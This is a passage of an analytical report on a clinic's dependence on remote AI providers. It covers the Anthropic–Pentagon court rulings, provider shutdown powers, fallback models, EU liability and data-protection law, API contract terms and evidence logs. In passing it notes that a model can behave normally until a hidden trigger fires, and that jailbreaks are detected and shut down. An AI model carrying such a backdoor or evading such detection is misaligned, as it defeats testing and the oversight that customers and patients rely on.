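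A deployed copy also stayed the same until someone replaced it. To change Claude, Anthropic had to train a new model, which cloud companies and the Pentagon would test before anyone used it. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce its two restrictions, and it might not have known if the Pentagon had broken them. The district court described the restrictions as a purely contractual limit.

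The clinic has far less protection than the Pentagon. Its provider runs the machine, handles every letter in readable form and can change or stop the service at any time. To get the same protection, the clinic would need a copy of the model on hardware that the provider could not reach.

### Two courts, two laws

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
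| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Similar acts, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views |
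| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one before the penalties | The need for speed allowed one afterwards |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The designation stands |

The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive, so Anthropic's good intentions did not matter. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

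Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, Katsas had said that AI would be totally different three months later, according to Axios's *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The majority also took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model could stop working and cause a military operation to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

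Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should have a similar meaning to the other verbs in the law's list, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, the law covers deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not a contractor openly enforcing restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

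### Control over this copy and control over the next

The two courts could reach different results partly because the laws differ. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The descriptions of the technology are also compatible. Anthropic can't access or change a copy that the Pentagon is already running, but the Pentagon will soon want a newer one, and Anthropic decides how to train it.

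A vendor's ability to restrict, change or withdraw a model gives it more power over customers that need new versions quickly. Armed forces that expect opponents to use the latest models can't keep an old one for long. A clinic that uses a model to sort referral letters among a dozen departments might keep the same one for years, if it can keep a copy.

The argument about training applies equally to Anthropic's competitors, since every developer shapes its next model. The government conceded before Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It relied instead on trust, and she concluded that it was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that on 4 March, after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. The government had since discussed using Mythos for sensitive work, which seemed inconsistent with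 a fear of sabotage.

The Pentagon can answer that Anthropic, unlike other vendors, had said in advance that there were lawful uses it would not permit. According to Michael, Anthropic also suggested that the department call it in real time to request exceptions, which would be of little use to a commander in combat. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. But before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Judge Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it.

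Judge Lin also observed that the government had not explained why testing each new model before use would be insufficient. Such tests can miss a problem because a model can behave normally until it encounters a hidden trigger. But this is a reason to be cautious with any vendor, including one that has agreed to allow every lawful use.

Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but the two sides disagreed about whether it could also label Anthropic a security risk and restrict what other companies did with Anthropic's products. Judge Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the wider boycott, while the D.C. Circuit's decision keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. A defence contractor therefore has to consider whether its use of Claude falls under the remaining designation.

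Both disputes may continue. Axios expected the government to appeal Judge Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary almost unchecked power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because the court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

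### Why providers keep an off switch

Some of these powers also protect customers. Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks, so its plan for Fable 5 relies partly on detecting successful attacks and shutting them down. It could not do that with a copy running on an attacker's own computer. A provider that can suspend accounts can also stop someone who has stolen the clinic's API key from using it.

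Central control also makes it easier to repair a faulty model. When Anthropic fixed its serving bugs in 2025, customers got the repairs without installing anything. If a developer finds a dangerous fault in a model whose weights are public, it can publish a warning and a new version, but it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. For example, DeepSeek could not recall every copy of R1 even if it confirmed the security problem CrowdStrike reported.

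Amodei argued for restrictions on the grounds that the developer knows how its model fails. This argument is strongest when the developer has test results that the customer lacks. It is weaker when the customer can test the model for its own purpose, or when the objection is moral rather than technical. Anthropic raised both technical and moral objections with the Pentagon, which is one reason the two sides could not settle the dispute by testing the model.

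Providers have an economic reason to retire old versions, since each one they keep running occupies processors that could serve a newer one. They may reasonably charge customers who want an old version for longer, but those customers need enough notice to decide whether to pay.

### Preparing for a withdrawal

A second provider is usually the cheapest protection against a commercial dispute or a suspended account. At the invented prices used earlier, running the clinic's 100 test referrals on the backup weekly would cost about $48 a year. Staff time for a second contract and a second set of prompts would cost far more.

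The clinic should choose the second provider based on the likely threats. Buying Claude from another cloud company would have helped Windsurf's users, but it would do little against an order that covers the model everywhere. A model from another American developer would have stayed available under the June directive, which named only two of Anthropic's models. A broader US rule might block that model too, so a European clinic that fears such a rule would want a provider outside the United States. France's Mistral is an obvious candidate, though Nolan reports that its models trail the American ones.

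If the clinic runs an open-weight model on its own machine, the provider can't switch it off. The clinic can keep the file, test it once and use it for as long as the hardware works. The clinic's government could still prohibit the model's use, and the developer could stop publishing new versions. The strongest open models are some months behind the best closed ones and come mainly from Chinese companies, so keeping one in reserve makes the clinic less dependent on American decisions but means it must decide whom it trusts to train its model.

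The cost depends mostly on whether the machine is always running. Suppose the clinic rents 16 processors for Kimi K2 at $3 each an hour:

16 × $3 × 24 × 365 ≈ $420,000 a year

If it handles 50 letters on each of 260 working days, that is about $32 a letter, compared with roughly one cent through an API at the earlier prices. If it rents the machines only during a withdrawal, for ten hours a day, it pays $480 a day, or just under $10 a letter. It would need to save the weights and prepare the software in advance. It might also struggle to find 16 free processors when many other customers have just lost the same service.

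A much smaller model would run on a single local machine. The clinic would accept more errors and send more letters to staff, but it could start immediately. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told Nolan that smaller, more efficient models may also be a better investment for Europe as a whole than trying to match the scale of the American ones. The European Commission's plans are much more expensive. The Commission aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, as part of a technology package that targets about €422 billion in investment over a decade.

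Escrow is a possible middle course. A neutral company holds a copy of the software and releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting it. This is common for ordinary business software, but AI developers have strong reasons to refuse it for their best models, because the weights are their most valuable asset and a leak could not be undone. The clinic would also have to pay for escrow and find the hardware to run the model. An export control order could bind the escrow company too, so the clinic might be unable to get the copy in the very situation it had feared.

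A contract can require the provider to give notice, keep a dated version available for a fixed period and help with the move to a replacement. For the clinic, 90 days would be enough to test another model and switch gradually. Such a clause costs little, but small customers may struggle to get it because they usually have to accept standard terms. The clinic should read the exceptions closely, since a provider will want to act at once against suspected misuse and must obey the law. No clause could have delayed the June directive. If the clinic buys through a router or a software company, it also needs that company to promise to pass on any notice it receives.

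These measures protect against different events, so the clinic can combine cheap versions of them. It could ask for notice in its contract, keep a tested account with a second developer and store a small open model on its own computer. If the clinic lost access to both developers' models on a Friday evening, the small model could sort the clear referrals on Monday, and nurses could read the rest.

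## Who is answerable when a remote model causes harm

Suppose the clinic is in Ireland, and the reply to Mrs Halvorsen's letter rates her case "routine". The software books an appointment eight weeks away. In the sixth week she faints again and breaks her hip. A cardiologist is ready to testify that an urgent appointment would probably have prevented the injury.

The word "routine" may have come from an ordinary mistake by the model, a serving bug, a substituted model, a router that changed the reply, or the clinic's own vague instruction. Each party holds a different part of the evidence.

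| Party | What it can show | What it can't show alone | Whom it might claim against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Halvorsen | The letter, the delay and the injury | How the rating came about | The clinic, and possibly the companies behind it |
| Clinic | The request it sent and the reply it received | What the provider sent, and which model ran | The company it has a contract with, here the router |
| Router | What passed through it, if it kept records | That its own records are honest | The provider, under a separate contract |
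| Provider | Its logs and server history, while they last | What the clinic received and why it acted on it | Its customer, for breaking the terms of service |

If the provider deletes ordinary requests within 30 days, its copy will be gone by the sixth week unless someone asked it to keep one. Mrs Halvorsen's simplest claim is against the clinic, which owed her reasonable care. Her lawyers can argue that a person should have read a letter about a 75-year-old who had fainted, without knowing what happened inside the model. How much of the compensation the clinic can pass on is much harder to establish.

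### Data protection: the clinic and its processors

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the clinic is the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The router would normally be a processor, a company that handles the data on the clinic's behalf, and the provider behind it would be a sub-processor.

Article 28 allows the clinic to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, under a written contract. The processor, here the router, must follow the clinic's documented instructions, keep the data secure, delete or return the data when the service ends, and allow audits. It also needs the clinic's written permission to use a sub-processor. If that permission is general, the router must tell the clinic about planned changes so that the clinic can object. The router must pass the same duties on to the sub-processor,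 and it is liable to the clinic if the sub-processor fails to meet them.

A router's operator therefore breaks Article 28 if the router's fallback sends the letter to a company the clinic never authorised. A clinic also breaks it by using a shadow API without a data protection contract. If the letter leaves the EU, the clinic also needs a legal basis for the transfer, such as a Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, or standard contract clauses backed by an assessment of the local law.

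Under Article 82, Mrs Halvorsen can claim compensation for harm, including distress, caused by a breach of the GDPR. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty the GDPR places on processors or went against the data controller's lawful instructions. If the clinic and the router are both responsible, she can collect the full amount from either, and the one that paid can recover the other's share.

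These rules are better suited to a data leak than to a patient's broken hip, because a wrong urgency rating is not in itself a privacy breach. Article 22 is more relevant because it restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person, with tighter limits where the decision uses health data. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. A patient could argue the same about an urgency rating that no person reviews. But SCHUFA compiled scores for its own business, while the clinic's provider acts on the clinic's instructions, so the claim would still be mainly against the clinic.

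### The AI Act's duties along the chain

In the EU's AI Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, even if another company runs the servers. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. If the clinic built its own referral software around a remote model, it is probably both the deployer and the AI Act provider of that software. The model's developer is the AI Act provider of the model.

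The developer must already give the clinic some information. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations. Developers have until August 2027 for models already on the market when the rule began. The documentation includes permitted uses, input formats and types of training data. The article doesn't entitle the clinic to the weights or to the provider's log of a particular request.

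Stricter duties apply to high-risk systems, which include systems for emergency patient triage and much medical software. A program that only chooses a department might fall outside this category, but one that ranks patients by urgency is less likely to. Article 25 of the AI Act determines who carries the duties when several companies are involved. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the Act if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or repurposes a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk use.

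The original developer must then cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk use. Anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing on what information and access the system's maker will get. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. OpenAI could cite this to argue that the clinic took on the high-risk use alone. A court would have to decide whether choosing an appointment date is part of treatment.

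The EU has postponed these high-risk duties through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to the law firm VdA, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products. The amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

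Companies can face fines under the AI Act, but the Act doesn't itself provide compensation for patients. A company's violation can still help a patient's case, because under the EU's new product liability rules a court presumes a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. The postponement therefore delays one of the easier ways for patients covered by those new rules to prove a defect.

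### Compensation without proving carelessness

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless. The directive expressly includes software. Recital 13, part of its explanatory introduction, adds that this holds even when people use the software over a network.

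The directive covers products first placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, after a correction in May moved the start by one day. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. The clinic was already using its system when Mrs Halvorsen's letter arrived in early December, so she would probably have to rely on the old rules. A patient whose clinic first switched on such a system in January 2027 could use the new ones.

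That patient could claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. The clinic couldn't use the directive for its lost income, since it protects only natural persons. Several companies might owe the patient compensation:

- The clinic, because a "manufacturer" includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.
- The provider, if the remote model counts as a component that made the clinic's system defective. A component can be a digital service without which the product can't perform one of its functions.
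- The importer or authorised representative, if the manufacturer is outside the EU.
- A router that sells the model under its own brand, or one that supplies it and can't name an EU-based responsible company or its own supplier within a month of the patient's request.

The last rule could be useful against a shadow API, provided the patient can find out who runs it. Most services in the shadow API audit had operators whose identity could not be verified.

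A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. They aren't entitled to expect a perfect model, since nurses misjudge letters too. A court would consider how the maker presented the product, which favours a provider that warned against medical use. It would also consider the product's foreseeable uses, which may favour the patient.

The provider might also argue that the patient's complaint is about information, which recital 13 excludes from the definition of a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper with harmful health advice was not a defective product. The patient's lawyers would answer that the clinic's software, which could book appointments, acted on the rating automatically, so the harm came from a running program rather than from someone reading a text. Courts have not yet settled whether a model's reply counts as information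 or as part of a product.

The directive's rules on evidence may help patients more than its definitions do. Once a patient shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. If the provider has that evidence and refuses to disclose it, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The provider can try to rebut either presumption.

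Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They can't use this defence for software or updates still under their control, so a provider that runs its own model could still be liable for a serving bug introduced after the sale. A provider can defend itself by proving that the clinic's design or instructions caused the defect. If more than one company is liable, the patient can recover full compensation from any of them, and the companies can divide the cost later.

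### Extra protection for banks

Financial regulators worry that one technology supplier's failure could disrupt many banks, so the law requires banks' contracts to include terms that a clinic has to negotiate. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, a bank stays fully responsible for its legal obligations when it uses outside technology, and it must keep a register of its technology contracts. Those contracts must specify where the supplier processes data, how it will help after an incident and when the bank can end the contract. For important functions, they must also include measurable service levels, rights to inspect and audit, and a transition period when the contract ends.

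EU supervisors can oversee a supplier directly if they designate it as critical. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that used Claude through Amazon would therefore be using a supervised supplier. But the supervision concerns the resilience of the service, so it focuses more on outages than on a bad answer about one customer's loan.

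In the United Kingdom, the Treasury can designate "critical third parties" under a 2023 law, and the regulators' detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025. Designated suppliers must test their resilience and report serious incidents, while the banks keep their own responsibilities. Neither regime compensates a bank's customers. A clinic could ask its provider for the clauses DORA lists, but no financial supervisor would make the provider accept them.

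### An airline's chatbot and a hiring program

Courts have begun to decide whether an organisation can blame the software it uses. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights, applied for the discount, and learned that the airline didn't give it to customers who had already travelled.

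In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Another page gave the correct rule, but this did not excuse the airline because Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

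The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but under its reasoning the clinic would be unlikely to avoid liability to Mrs Halvorsen by blaming the model. Nobody asked the tribunal to consider a claim against the chatbot's supplier, so it remains unclear whether the clinic could recover any compensation it paid her from its own supplier.

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a software supplier, and none of the employers he had applied to. Mobley is a Black man over forty with a disability, and he had applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. According to Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, he got none of them and was often rejected within minutes and before a person at the employer had opened his file.

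US law prohibits discrimination by an employer or "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because its software, as he described it, took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let him argue that the software had a discriminatory effect. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for older applicants across the country to join the age claim. Workday said it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

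An agent normally works under the control of the person it serves. Chang argues that Workday meets this condition, although its customers can't inspect its decision rules, because these employers keep the right of control even if they seldom use it. They can end the contract, turn off features, audit the results and override a rejection. A database company that stores applications without scoring them would fall outside the theory, because it doesn't influence the decision.

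The case is still far from a verdict. On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin let claims under California law proceed, including claims over jobs in other states and countries. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim that the software screened out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. Workday says the claims are false, its tools look only at qualifications, and they don't make hiring decisions. In July she refused to let Workday appeal before the case ends, according to *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026).

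Employers may still have to pay. The court ordered Workday to hand over its customer list, and Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* warns of joint liability and of disputes between Workday and its customers over who pays.

The clinic's provider resembles Workday in that its model's rating could determine how long a patient waits. But Workday designs and sells software for hiring, while a general model has thousands of uses, and the clinic wrote the instructions for this use. The agency theory also depends on the wording of discrimination laws, so it wouldn't automatically apply to a medical injury.

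Another US case more closely resembled one about supplying an underlying model. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against Character.AI and against Google, which the boy's mother accused of helping to build the technology. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how far Google was responsible. Neither this case nor the hiring case involved a customer's own software calling a general model over an API, so the clinic could draw only a rough analogy from them.

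### What the API contracts leave to the customer

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement. A newer OpenAI agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such terms. An indemnity is a promise to defend the other side against a claim and pay the resulting costs.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 version |
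|---|---|---|
| Limit on damages | Fees from the previous 12 months | The same, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Accuracy | No promise; the customer must evaluate outputs and decide when a person should review them | The service matches its documentation, but there is no promise of accurate answers |
| Provider's indemnity | Claims over intellectual property | Claims over intellectual property |
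| Customer's indemnity | Claims related to its inputs or to prohibited uses | Claims related to its application, its content or a breach of the agreement |
| Suspension | Notice where reasonable; no liability for losses | Notice where reasonable; help with restoring access |

At the invented prices used earlier, each letter costs $0.0093. The clinic sends 50 letters on each of 260 working days, so its yearly bill, and with it the limit on damages, is

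50 × 260 × $0.0093 ≈ $121

Suppose Mrs Halvorsen's surgery, care and other losses come to $300,000. The $121 limit would cover about 0.04% of that. Anthropic's terms also exclude indirect losses, such as the clinic's lost business. As a European customer, the clinic would have to try to settle the dispute informally and then go to arbitration in Dublin, where the arbitrator would probably cost far more than $121.

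The clinic doesn't get the same protection when a provider claims against it, because the limits don't apply to indemnities. If Mrs Halvorsen sued OpenAI, the company could argue that the claim concerned the clinic's application, so the clinic had to defend it and pay. If she sued Anthropic, it could argue that the claim was related to the clinic's input. The clinic might reply that the claim was about the output, and that Anthropic loses this protection to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach or violation of law.

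These clauses can't reduce what a patient receives, because she never agreed to them. The new EU directive also prevents companies from limiting their liability to an injured person by contract, but it leaves claims between the companies to national law. A clinic that paid the patient in full and then sued the provider for a share could therefore face the $121 limit again. Anthropic's terms extend that limit to strict product liability as far as the law allows.

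Many cloud companies give customers a refund, called a service credit, when uptime falls below a promised level, but in OpenAI's 2025 agreement "service credits" means money the customer has paid in advance. Anthropic provides its service "as available" and doesn't promise uninterrupted use. A larger customer may be able to negotiate an uptime guarantee, but a refund of a few dollars would not make up for a morning's missed referrals.

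Customers have only limited rights to inspect the service. OpenAI would supply its latest independent audit report once a year, on written request. The report covers security controls, so it wouldn't help the clinic find out why the model answered "routine". OpenAI barred customers from buying or selling API keys, and Anthropic prohibits reselling without approval. A clinic that bought access through a shadow API would have no contract with the provider and might not know whom to sue.

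### Records that could settle a dispute

The clinic's records should allow someone who wasn't there to reconstruct the booking.

| What to keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The exact request, with instructions, tool definitions and settings | Whether the clinic's own wording caused the error |
| The unedited reply, request ID and any signature | What the software received |
| The model version requested and the one reported | What the clinic ordered, and what somebody said it got |
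| The router, the provider named in the reply, and every retry | Who may have handled the letter |
| The time of each step, from a reliable clock | Whether the request fell within a known incident |
| The action the software took | Whether the booking matched the reply |
| The name of any approver, what the screen showed, and the time taken | Whether the person had a real chance to notice the error |

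A record of an approval proves little unless it also shows what was on the approver's screen. If a receptionist saw only "cardiology, routine" and approved it two seconds later, a court may give the approval little weight.

Keeping logs for six months would meet the AI Act's minimum for deployers of high-risk systems once that duty applies. But under the new product liability directive, a patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, usually with a final cutoff ten years after the product went on the market. The clinic could store the relevant exchange alongside the patient's medical record, under the same protection, and delete the rest sooner.

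Even a complete log may not convince the other side, because the clinic wrote it and could have changed it after the accident. The clinic could send a hash of each day's log to an independent timestamping service. This would show that nobody altered the log later, but not that it was accurate to begin with.

The clinic's log also records only what the clinic sent and received. If the router changed "urgent" to "routine" in the reply, the log would show "routine", and only a receipt signed by the provider could reveal the change. The model name in the reply wouldn't reveal it, and neither would running the request again months later.

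The clinic should therefore ask the router and the provider to preserve their records as soon as it learns of the injury. If the clinic arranged zero retention to protect its patients, the provider may have nothing to preserve. The EU directive's presumption of a defect wouldn't help, because it applies to a company that withholds evidence it has. Keeping an encrypted copy at the clinic would reduce the conflict between protecting privacy and keeping evidence, although the copy would lack the provider's internal logs.

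Courts don't always need technical proof of what a model did. Moffatt won with a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, which the airline had admitted was misleading. Air Canada produced no evidence of a different discounted fare, so the tribunal assumed that such evidence wouldn't have helped the airline. It also rejected Air Canada's contractual defence because the company hadn't supplied the contract. A clinic that kept no records could lose to Mrs Halvorsen in the same way.

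### Who should bear the loss

There is a reasonable case for leaving the loss with the clinic. It chose to delegate, it knows what a delay can do to a heart patient, and it can have a nurse check the routine ratings. The provider can't know from one request what the clinic will do with the answer. If an accident like Mrs Halvorsen's had a one-in-50 chance each year, the expected cost would be $6,000 a year, about 50 times the clinic's bill. A provider that had to carry this risk would charge much more or refuse medical customers.

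But only the provider can inspect a closed model and the servers that run it. When Anthropic's routing error made replies worse in August 2025, no customer could search the company's systems for the cause. A provider's repair also protects every customer at once, so thousands of clinics don't each have to build their own defences. A provider that loses at most $121 has little financial reason to take more care over this clinic, though it still has a reputation to protect.

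In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The clinic is probably that party when the model makes an ordinary mistake of a kind the provider had warned about. The provider is that party when the cause is a serving bug or an undisclosed change of model, and the router is when the cause is an altered reply. Applying this rule requires knowing the cause, but the evidence is spread among companies with reasons not to share it.

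The new EU directive is sensible for patients, who can recover damages from any liable company and may benefit from a presumption in their favour when a company withholds evidence. Between the companies, the standard contracts leave almost all liability with the customer. This is defensible for ordinary errors, since the clinic can add checks and buy insurance, but much harder to defend for faults that only the provider could have found. A fairer contract would set a higher limit on the provider's liability for those faults.

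### Auditors inside the AI companies

Outside auditors could supply some of the knowledge customers lack. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before there are agreed standards to measure the companies against.

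Two of these companies also let outside researchers work closely with their staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

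A clinic choosing between providers could read these reports for signs of poor controls or troubling model behaviour. Nothing announced so far entitles it to have an assessor examine a disputed request, and the accord doesn't cover the small router in the middle. A report could still matter after an accident, because the EU directive lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard to prove if the manufacturer's own embedded assessor had described the defect before the patient was hurt.
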